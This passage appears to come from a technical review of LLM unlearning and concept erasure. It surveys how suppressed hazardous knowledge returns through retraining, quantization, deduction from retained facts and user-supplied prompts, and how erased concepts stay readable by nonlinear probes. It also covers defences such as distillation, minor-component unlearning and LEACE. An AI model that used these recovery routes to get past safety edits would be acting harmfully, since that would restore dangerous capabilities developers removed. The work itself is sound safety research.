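Other researchers had already found that unlearned knowledge returns easily. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training the model on five samples of text whose content it was supposed to retain raised its accuracy to 62.4%. More recently, Tang and Khanna (2026) report in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* that 32 steps of retraining closed over half the gap between a model unlearned with SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, and the original model.

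Fast relearning alone doesn't show that a model retained the knowledge, because a model that never had it might also learn it quickly. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) therefore compared unlearned models with one trained from scratch without the data. Retraining brought the forgotten knowledge back after a wide variety of unlearning methods, but the model trained from scratch stayed at 50% accuracy.

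Knowledge can return even without retraining. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which is called quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that unlearned models tended to recover forgotten text when rounded to 4 bits, while models rounded to 8 bits behaved much like the unrounded ones. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, for example, rounding to one decimal place turns both into 0.3 and erases the change, but rounding to two preserves it. A user who only wanted a smaller model could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

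*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) deals with pruning, in which researchers delete individual neurons associated with a concept. Pruning is more drastic than setting a feature to zero while the model runs, but further training can still bring the concept back.

### Methods that slow recovery

In *SoK*, a review of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify edits based on sparse autoencoders as methods intended to suppress knowledge. They add that many methods intended to remove knowledge may also only suppress it. Since 2025, several groups have tried to make suppressed knowledge harder to recover.

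The most radical approach is to move the model's permitted abilities into a new network through distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed why a new network might be necessary. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. The same happened with models that had learned multiplication and division. A model may therefore still have knowledge in its weights even if its outputs match those of a model that never had it.

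A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The new students again relearned more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The slowdown depended on the teacher. The RMU teacher still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and its student relearned faster.

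Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the model is undamaged, and at α = 1 nothing of it is left. More damage made relearning slower but repair more costly. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing power. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also mixes random numbers into the weights, in repeated small doses.

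On WMDP, Lee and colleagues' method slowed relearning in Gemma 2 2B, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance. The team attributes the lower scores to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. In principle, a developer could use a model with clamped features as the teacher and get a student with no clamp to remove, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. The student might also reproduce the unusually low probabilities that can reveal a suppressed answer.

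Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, leave the network in place and change which parts of its activations the unlearning affects. They sorted the directions in activation space by how much activations vary along them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the other directions, which they call minor components, lasted better. Their theory, which treats training as approximately linear, predicts that the share of a change that retraining reverses is

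1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only 3%, and it will need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the high-variance directions from the calculation that guides unlearning. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of some internal layers unlike the originals. They also used CIR, an existing technique that filters common directions out of each weight update. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's percentage accuracy before and after retraining, measured with Deeb and Roger's held-out design.

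| Method | Biology, before | Biology, after | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | Dates, before | Dates, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 30.8 | 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

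The original model scored 64.0% on biology, 57.6% on cybersecurity and 68.4% on dates. With the last combination, retraining brought biology back only to 26.4%, barely above guessing, and MMLU fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. This is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested.

Most of the improvement came from CIR. On biology, adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered the score after retraining from 58.8% to 29.7%, and adding MCU lowered it by another 3.3 points. Adding MCU to RMU without CIR made little difference except on dates. The result also depends on how many directions the method removes. With two directions, the biology score after retraining was 36.7%, worse than without MCU. With 4 to 32, it stayed between 24% and 26%. Xiao and colleagues focused on retraining and left resistance to adversarial prompts and quantization for later work. They warn developers not to treat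 the method as a complete safety guarantee.

A third group of methods is designed to make retraining inefficient. Retraining changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the model's error on the forgotten material. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) train a model so that its weights lie on a plateau, where small changes in any direction barely affect this error, so an attacker's first steps achieve little.

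Earlier work had tried to slow retraining by making the error surface curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For simple bowl-shaped error functions, a standard result limits the squared distance to the best weights after t steps to at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. This limit halves in about 7 steps when κ is 10 and about 693 when κ is 1,000. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that it is only an upper limit, so an attacker may retrain the model much faster. They prove lower limits on the remaining error that depend on both κ and the steepness of the error along the way, so they aim for both a high κ and a plateau.

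They report that their models resist relearning better and largely keep their general abilities. But their proofs assume that a model's error has the same simple bowl shape, which is not true of real language models. With that shape, retraining with a suitable step size always reaches the lowest error eventually. The theory therefore describes a delay, which an attacker with more time or computing power can overcome.

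### What a failed recovery leaves open

A successful recovery can refute a claim of removal, provided that the test could not have supplied the answers. Suppose that someone without the model could only guess among four equally likely answers, and that an attacker who has the model names the right one with probability p. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, then gives a minimum for the information in the weights, in bits:

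I ≥ 2 − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 3

Here H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the attacker is right. If the attacker succeeds half the time, the weights must hold at least 0.21 bits about the average answer, so the information has not been removed. If the attacker does no better than guessing, the minimum is zero, but the weights could still hold all two bits in a form that this attacker couldn't use. No number of failed attempts can prove removal, because the next attacker may use a better method.

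Recovery can fail even when a model still has the knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that their test might miss facts that a model hides one by one in different places, because retraining on some would not bring back the others. It also cannot test a skill such as programming, which does not divide into unrelated facts. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually took fewer samples when the retraining text had the same format as the text used for unlearning, so a tester who chose a different format could mistake suppression for removal.

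*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to mid-2026, mainly on methods that change the weights. It concludes that no type of method it reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the data, and that current evaluations cannot certify removal.

A model that resists one round of retraining may also fail to resist another. RepNoise, a method from 2024, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that retraining cannot easily restore that material. Deeb and Roger obtained a protected model from RepNoise's developers and retrained it with a much wider range of settings. It then answered questions held out from the retraining as accurately as the original model did after the same retraining.

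## Rebuilding a removed fact from what was kept, and the comparison with linkage

A recovery test checks whether a model's weights still contain a deleted answer. Even if they don't, they may still contain other facts that imply it, and a user who asks for those facts can work out the answer. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for dangerous procedures, but the facts are easier to count in a family tree.

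### Forgetting one aunt

Suppose a model knows ten facts about an invented family, and Ben asks its developer to make it forget that Anna is his aunt.

| What the facts establish | Facts the model knows |
|---|---|
| Anna is Ben's aunt | Ben's aunt is Anna (the target); Anna's nephew is Ben |
| Clara is Ben's mother | Ben's mother is Clara; Clara's child is Ben; Ben's father is Evan; Evan's wife is Clara |
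| Anna is Clara's sister | Clara's sister is Anna; Anna's sister is Clara; Clara's mother is Dora; Anna's mother is Dora |

If the developer deletes only the target, the model still retains the facts that Ben's mother is Clara and that Clara's sister is Anna. Together, these imply that Anna is Ben's aunt. Deleting "Clara's sister is Anna" as well doesn't help, because "Anna's sister is Clara" means the same thing, and the two women can also be identified as sisters because they have the same mother.

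To block every route, the developer has to delete the nephew fact and remove either the identity of Ben's mother or the link between the sisters. Removing either one takes three deletions. For the mother, these are the two direct statements and one of the two facts about Evan (assuming that a father's wife is the mother). The developer must therefore delete four other facts along with the target, half of everything the model stored about the family, and Ben wanted none of those four deleted.

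Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a definition. The deductive closure of a set of facts, written Ω, is everything that follows from them when someone applies a list of rules until nothing new appears. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed and R the rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

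k ∉ Ω(K without U, R)

A deletion set is minimal if putting back any one of its facts makes k deducible again. The family above has four minimal sets of five facts each, counting the target. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts in a larger invented family. Preventing the deduction of a single fact could require more than ten deletions.

### Tests of deep unlearning

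That larger family had 100 people, with 400 relationships, 300 biographical details and 48 rules. Wu and colleagues taught the facts to four models and then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. They measured recall (the share of a minimal deletion set that the model lost) and accuracy (the share of all other facts that it kept). If a model lost only the facts identifying Ben's aunt and Anna's nephew and the fact that Ben's mother is Clara, its recall would be three-fifths and the target would still follow from the facts it kept.

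The table shows percentage accuracy once recall had reached at least 80%. The last two methods overtrain a copy of the model on the target and then push the original away from the copy, either in its weights (task vector) or in its output probabilities (Who's Harry Potter).

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66 | 53 | 56 | 13 |
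| Phi-1.5 | 62 | 41 | 56 | 21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77 | 69 | 64 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 74 | 63 | 19 |

Even in the best result, 77%, removing one fact meant losing about 160 others. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so the loss comes from also removing the facts that imply it. A recall of 80% is still a failure by Wu and colleagues' definition, because the remaining facts can imply the target.

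This was a closed world in which the researchers knew every fact and every rule. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested real facts instead in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness*. They chose 200 facts that each of two models knew, from a database built largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they collected the related facts that the model still stated with confidence, in chains of up to three links. Another language model then rated how strongly these facts supported the target fact, from 0 to 5.

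Counting the related facts lowered the measured effect of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases, and by more than 30% in over half. These are relative changes, and some of the starting scores were close to zero. One method's score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007 on a scale where 1 is complete success. The score for NPO on Llama 3 8B is more informative. It fell from 0.69 to 0.59 in a version that left 94% of the model's answers about neighboring facts unchanged.

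Many of the inferences were informed guesses rather than deductions. One model seemed to have lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It retained the facts that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The lost fact does not follow logically from these two, but someone who knew both would probably guess it. A developer who wanted to prevent such guesses would have to delete far more than the deductive closure requires.

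Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to delete as little as possible. For each target fact, they search for chains of facts that connect the two entities in it, partly by asking the model and partly by reading names from its hidden layers. They then calculate a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain they found. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it. They tested this on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters. The table gives their results with NPO. "Chains" is how much the supporting chains were weakened on average, from 0 to 1, and "nearby" is the share of answers about neighboring facts that stayed the same.

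| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B, chains | Qwen3.5-27B, nearby | Gemma 4 31B, chains | Gemma 4 31B, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The model with the perfect score in the last row was ruined, and it also scored zero on a reasoning test. The minimum cut is clearly the better compromise, but an average over chains is the wrong measure for a guarantee, because an attacker needs only one chain that still works. The cut also can't break a chain that the search missed. In Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a search of a reference database built from the books found 2,794. The method also weakens as the list of secrets grows. The average score across five unlearning methods on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73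 with 200.

Some supporting facts may also be hard to delete. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning connected facts, found that commonsense relations were significantly harder to unlearn than specific facts from Wikidata, and many inferences rely on common sense.

None of these teams tested feature ablation. A feature usually covers a whole subject, so ablating it might also suppress supporting facts on that subject. Ablating a "family relationships" feature could suppress all ten facts about Ben's family, but the model might then be unable to discuss anyone's relatives. The harmless chemistry that supports a dangerous procedure would probably activate other features, which the developer would want to keep.

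### Facts a model infers during training

Even a model retrained without any document that states a fact can infer that fact from the remaining documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by replacing the names of five large cities, including Paris, with codes such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between each hidden city and known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no single statement identified the hidden city.

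The trained models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked which food is common in the city, with foods from neighboring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. GPT-3.5 without this training essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, which suggests that the trained models made the inference during training and not when they answered.

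In another task, the models saw only the results of individual coin flips. At 90% confidence, it takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Judged by the probabilities they gave for the two options, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models distinguished the coins.

Treutlein and colleagues made the task easier than it would be with real training data. Each city had about 5,000 consistent clues, all tied to one name, whereas clues to a dangerous fact would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. Performance was also unreliable on harder tasks. They concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer facts from scattered clues in cases that matter for safety. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, and current models are far more capable than either, so that conclusion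 is out of date. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models use facts stated in earlier training data to explain examples they are given later.

A developer who wants to remove a fact of this kind has no document to delete. Bogen and colleagues point out that removal works on separate pieces of training data and cannot target patterns that a model has learned across many of them. Ablation could in principle suppress the inferred fact, because it acts on what the model computes, whatever the source, but the developer would first have to know that the model had inferred it.

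### Facts a user supplies

A model that can neither recall a fact nor infer it may still be able to use it if a user puts it in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy example. A model has the concepts "cat", "big", "striped" and "gallops", and uses them to define a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can describe a big, striped cat under a new name, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" or "striped", and the model would lose the concept of a zebra too.

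The argument applies even to a model that was never trained on text about tigers, so no improvement in unlearning can answer it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They offer no experiments, and they limit the argument to dangerous or otherwise forbidden knowledge. This limit is sensible because a user who types someone's email address into a prompt learns nothing when the model repeats it. A user seeking dangerous knowledge, however, might supply a definition or a published article and have the model do the reasoning that they couldn't do themselves.

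Real unlearned models are worse at using supplied facts than this argument assumes. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made two models forget some of TOFU's invented authors, then asked about those authors with the correct answer included in the prompt. In Gemma 2B, three of the six unlearning methods, including RMU, reduced performance almost to zero. One RMU model responded with a string of repeated syllables.

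This failure shows that the edit disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up. It shouldn't count as protection, because a model that had never heard of the author could have copied the answer from the prompt. It would also annoy users who wanted help with their own records. Peng and colleagues fixed it by adding a training term that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's when the prompt contains the facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores with RMU rose from below 0.05 to 0.99 in Gemma and 0.97 in Qwen3 8B. Averaged over three methods, scores without the supplied facts changed by only about two or three points.

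The fix suits personal and copyrighted material, but for dangerous knowledge it would restore the ability that worries Shumailov and colleagues. However, Peng and colleagues' results don't show how well an unlearned model could work from a definition alone, because their prompts contained nearly the whole answer and so tested reading more than reasoning.

### Limiting what permitted answers add up to

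Checking each answer separately is not enough if harmless answers can together reveal protected information. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) defines this problem for systems of several AI agents that hold different data. A secret leaks by composition if someone can infer it from the agents' answers even though no agent states it.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a limit on the total. Take a question whose answer is forbidden. Let p be the probability that a person gives to the correct answer before using the model, and p′ the probability afterward. The impermissible information leakage is

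p′ × log₂(p′ / p)

in bits. If the model raises someone's confidence from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log₂ 9, or about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it leaks only 0.03 bits because the person still has almost no idea of the answer.

A system satisfies (k, ε)-information censorship if its expected leakage is at most ε for any set of k questions and any person whose starting beliefs belong to a stated class. This definition has the form of a guarantee, and leakage includes only what the model adds to what the person already believed.

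Glukhov and colleagues prove how the limit grows with the number of questions. If each answer alone leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most

kε + a term for the dependence between the answers

The second term is zero in some cases, such as when the person's starting beliefs determine the model's answers. Suppose it is zero and ε is 0.01 bits. Complete certainty about a forbidden question with four equally likely answers requires 2 bits, and the limit reaches 2 bits after 200 questions, so it no longer rules out complete certainty.

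They also describe a system that satisfies the definition. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 bits and ε is 0.01, the system can answer only 2% of the time, so honest users lose 98% of the model's value wherever the provider applies the rule. The provider could apply it only to sensitive subjects, but then a blank would show which questions are sensitive. Shumailov and colleagues similarly note that refusals can reveal to a malicious user which recipes are dangerous.

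The definition is sound, but nobody can yet calculate its worst case for a large language model, because doing so would require checking every possible prompt against every set of starting beliefs in the class. The definition also depends on a limit of k questions, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ask as many as they like.

### Ablation and de-identification compared

Glukhov and colleagues compare their problem with the early history of data privacy. Feature ablation seems to repeat the old mistake of deleting names and assuming that the rest is safe, and each part of a linkage attack has a rough counterpart:

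| De-identified data | Model with ablated features |
|---|---|
| Identifier, such as a name | Feature chosen for ablation |
| Quasi-identifier, such as birth date, ZIP code and sex | Correlated features and retained facts |
| Outside register, such as a voter list | Prompt or fine-tuning data |
| Published table | Published weights |

Removing names from a table and ablating a feature in a model both involve deciding in advance what to delete and leaving the rest. Deleting the name column removes the names from every copy of the table, and the data holder can check that they are gone. Ablation is weaker protection on this point because it leaves the weights unchanged, and the researcher can only infer from examples what the chosen feature represents.

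The comparison is useful here because retained facts, like quasi-identifiers, can reveal a secret together even when each reveals nothing alone. A hospital can at least list its columns and check them for k-anonymity, but a developer has no such list of what a model knows. Wang and colleagues' search shows how incomplete an attempted list can be, even for a single series of novels.

The comparison with linkage also fits the recovery of suppressed facts better than it fits deep unlearning. In a linkage attack, the released record still contains the diagnosis, and the attacker only has to find out whose it is. Suppressed knowledge is similar because it is still in the model. But someone who deduces that Anna is Ben's aunt has to derive that fact because it is missing from the model.

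In a linkage attack, a voter list helps only if it includes the person the attacker is looking for. Deeb and Roger recovered suppressed facts by fine-tuning the model on unrelated facts, so their attacker needed no information about the target. A prompt is more like the voter list, because it has to contain something relevant to the secret.

Unlike a table, a language model can also combine facts for a user who lacks the skill to do it. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents anonymized records and a second source with overlapping details, and asked for an ordinary analysis without asking who anyone was. Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Both differences weaken the case that ablation can protect a removed fact.

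The closest match is between a published table and published weights. Once other people have copies, neither the data holder nor the developer can control what they do with them or what they will know in ten years.

The comparison fails in three other respects, and the most important favors ablation. A provider that keeps the weights private can record every question, limit how many each customer asks and close suspicious accounts, which the publisher of a table cannot do. A limit like Glukhov and colleagues' would be meaningless without such control. The protection is imperfect, because one person can open several accounts or spread questions over several months. It also comes from hosting the model rather than from the ablation, and data holders get much the same benefit when they let approved researchers analyze records on a secure system.

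Dangerous knowledge, unlike a medical record, also concerns no single person and is often partly public. One correct match exposes a patient completely, but one recovered fact rarely lets anyone build a weapon. If a task required ten independent pieces of knowledge and an attacker could recover each with a probability of 80%, they would get all ten only 11% of the time. Suppression that would be unacceptable for patients might therefore still reduce the danger from a weapon. But an attacker who can check each step and try again would succeed more often, and because the knowledge is partly public, a user can find much of it elsewhere and put it in a prompt.

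Finally, if someone discovers a leak, a developer can retrain the model or change its ablation, then replace the version that customers use. This also favors ablation, but only while the provider keeps the weights private, and replacing the model can't take back answers that users already have. Downloaded weights are as hard to recall as AOL's search logs, which Ko and colleagues could still link to people 20 years later.

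## Proofs about erasing a concept from a model's activations

Failed attacks can't prove that a secret is gone, but a theorem can rule out untried attacks by the kinds of attacker it specifies. The strongest theorems about editing activations come from research on concept erasure, which tries to delete one labeled property from an activation and keep everything else. Much of this work is about fairness, such as preventing a hiring program from taking an applicant's gender into account.

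### Why zero covariance defeats linear predictors

An activation guards a concept against a class of predictors if none of them can predict the concept better than the best constant guess, which ignores the activation. If 60% of a group are women, the best constant guess gives "woman" a probability of 60% every time. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) compares predictors by their average loss, a penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions. It allows any convex loss, meaning one for which the average loss of several predictions is never lower than the loss of their average. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training losses, are both convex.

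They prove that activations guard a concept against all linear predictors exactly when every number in the activation has zero covariance with the concept. Take a concept y that is 1 for a share p of the examples and 0 for the rest. For each number hᵢ in the activation,

Cov(hᵢ, y) = p(1 − p) × (average of hᵢ when y = 1 − average of hᵢ when y = 0)

Zero covariance therefore means that both groups have the same average activation. A linear predictor's score is a · h + b, so its average score is also the same in both groups. Because the loss is convex, replacing every example's score with its group's average cannot raise the average loss. Every example then has the same score, so the new predictor is a constant guess. Therefore, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess.

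The theorem limits how far an attacker can reduce a convex loss, but not how often the attacker guesses correctly. Suppose a score is −1 for 90% of one group and 9 for the rest, and 1 for 90% of the other group and −9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, so the theorem applies. Yet an attacker who guesses the group from the sign of the score is right 90% of the time. The score is so far off in the other 10% of cases that, under a convex loss, these errors offset the correct guesses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ranking, where a linear score can still be informative when the group averages are equal.

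### The LEACE formula

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, brings the covariance to zero with the smallest average squared change that any linear edit can achieve:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

Here m is the average activation, and h − m is this activation's difference from the average. W whitens this difference, rescaling and mixing the numbers until they are uncorrelated and vary equally. P keeps only the part along the concept's direction. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation.

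To check that the edit works, let k be the list of covariances between the activation's numbers and the concept. The edit changes k to k − W⁺PWk. Wk is the concept's direction after whitening, so P leaves it unchanged and the result is k − k = 0. The edit removes one direction for a concept with two values, and at most 17 for a concept with 18 values, such as part of speech.

Whitening prevents unnecessary damage to the activation. Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept (1 or −1, equally often) plus an unrelated signal that averages zero, and the second number is the signal alone. When the signal is 5, the activation is (6, 5) or (4, 5). Setting the first number to its average would give (0, 5), which erases both the concept and a copy of the signal. LEACE gives (5, 5), which removes only the concept.

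In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, the ablation left the number that distinguishes them unchanged. LEACE, given the label "Ana or Ben", would turn both original activations into (4, 3, 0). Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on BERT's activations for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then guess the person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

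### Four points that LEACE leaves unchanged

Suppose an activation has two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the four combinations are equally common. The concept is whether the signs agree.

| Activation | Signs agree | Product of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | 1 |
| (1, −1) | no | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | no | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) in both groups, so the covariance is already zero and LEACE changes nothing. But anyone who multiplies the two numbers learns the concept every time. A model's next layer could do the same with two ordinary neurons, because

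max(0, h₁ + h₂) + max(0, −h₁ − h₂)

is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a case of this in DINOv2, an image model. The researchers used LEACE to erase information about an image's background at layer 9 while the model continued to train. Like Kaleem, they scored probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A new linear probe scored 0.59 at layer 9, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

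A linear attacker can sometimes succeed too, if someone else's classifier has already processed the activation. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied log-linear classifiers, which compute a linear score for each label and convert the scores into probabilities. However, they proved for a simplified version of these classifiers that the predicted label reveals no more about the concept than the activation's guard allows if the concept and the classifier's task both have two values.

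With four labels, the protection can fail completely. Suppose the labels have the directions (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the classifier chooses the label with the highest score. The activation (1, 1) gets scores of 2, 0, −2 and 0, so it gets the first label. Each of the four points gets its own label, and the first and third labels mean that the signs agree. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations with an older linear method and built classifiers designed to leak it. Those with four to eight labels recovered almost all the information about gender. An ordinary classifier might leak much less, but the guarantee doesn't rule out leakage on this scale.

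A language model's output layer is also a log-linear classifier, with one label for each token in its vocabulary. The next token could therefore reveal a concept even if the last hidden layer guards it against every linear predictor. (Reisizadeh and colleagues' theorem concerns the opposite gap, where the hidden state holds a secret that the next token barely reveals.)

### Perfect erasure and its price

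To stop every attacker who sees only the edited activation, the activation must be statistically independent of the concept. Their mutual information is then zero, and no amount of computing power can help. An eraser could achieve this by outputting the same activation every time, but the model would be useless. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much information can survive:

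I(r(h); h) ≤ H(h | y)

The left side is how much the edited activation reveals about the original. The right side is how uncertain someone who knows only the concept would be about the original activation. The proof assumes finitely many possible activations, none of which occurs both with and without the concept.

In the four-point example, specifying a point takes two bits, or one if you already know whether the signs agree. Perfect erasure can therefore preserve at most one bit. An eraser can reach this limit by keeping the first number and deleting the second, since the first number is 1 half the time whether or not the signs agree. This eraser loses one bit, which is exactly the amount of information needed to describe the concept.

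An eraser can reach the limit if the activations in each group have the same set of probabilities, as the pairs of points do here, but real activations are less regular. If the two points in one pair had probabilities of 50% and 50%, and those in the other had 90% and 10%, the eraser would have to change some activations at random to make the groups look alike, which would destroy more information. Researchers also need to know the probabilities to build the eraser, and for real activations they can only estimate them from samples.

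Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove a related result for erasers that are neural networks. If the eraser's output is independent of the concept, and a second network can rebuild the original activation exactly from this output and the concept, then the eraser has kept as much other information as possible. But the theorem assumes this independence, which someone protecting a secret would want proved, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not achieve it. They also assume that the concept is unrelated to everything else in the activation. When it is related, no edit can erase the concept and keep all the other information. For example, anyone who knows who Ben's mother is and who her sister is can work out who his aunt is.

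Belrose and colleagues doubt that a defender can protect a concept against all nonlinear attackers without damaging the activation, unless the defender knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and the defender would have to remove information that nobody can find.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures what is lost in practice when erasure must resist nonlinear attackers. Its method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of nonlinear dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only when two variables are independent. The researchers applied it to activations from tweets labeled for sentiment (happy or sad) and race. The race label was based on whether the tweet was in African-American or Standard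 American English.

They varied how strongly the labels were related. In the 80% sample, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets were in African-American English. In the 50% sample, the two labels were unrelated. The table shows how accurately sentiment could be predicted once Obliviator had reduced the attackers' accuracy on race to a given level.

| Attackers' accuracy on race | 50% sample | 60% sample | 70% sample | 80% sample |
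|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Strong protection lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point when the race and sentiment labels were unrelated, and by almost 15 points in the 80% sample. Akbari and colleagues attribute the difference to the skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. Another, simpler reason is that someone who knows only a tweet's sentiment can guess the race label correctly 80% of the time in that sample, so an activation cannot clearly reveal sentiment while hiding race. In separate tests with biographies, erasing gender did less damage to the activations of more capable language models, which separate gender from profession better.

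Obliviator's results are measurements, because its developers estimate the dependence from a sample and then check it with a set of attackers. Such a check can mislead. In one of their tests, after a simpler version of the erasure, neural-network attackers did no better than chance, but another type of nonlinear classifier was right about 80% of the time. Once the team reduced the number of dimensions in the activations, the neural networks did about as well as that classifier, so the information had still been there, but the networks had failed to learn to extract it.

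### Concepts that survive within groups

Even perfect erasure protects a concept only from attackers without relevant side knowledge. In the four-point example, perfect erasure leaves only the first number, which gives no information about whether the signs agree. But someone who already knows the second number can compare the two. Similarly, a voter list made it possible to identify patients in hospital records after their names had been removed.

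He and colleagues studied this problem in 19,237 chest X-rays. In their scenario, a hospital shares activations from an image model so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A tube appears in 39% of the X-rays that show a collapsed lung and in about 1% of the others.

Erasing the tube across the whole collection is not the same as erasing it among patients with the same diagnosis. The total covariance has two parts:

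Cov(h, tube) = average covariance within the diagnosis groups + covariance due to differences between the groups

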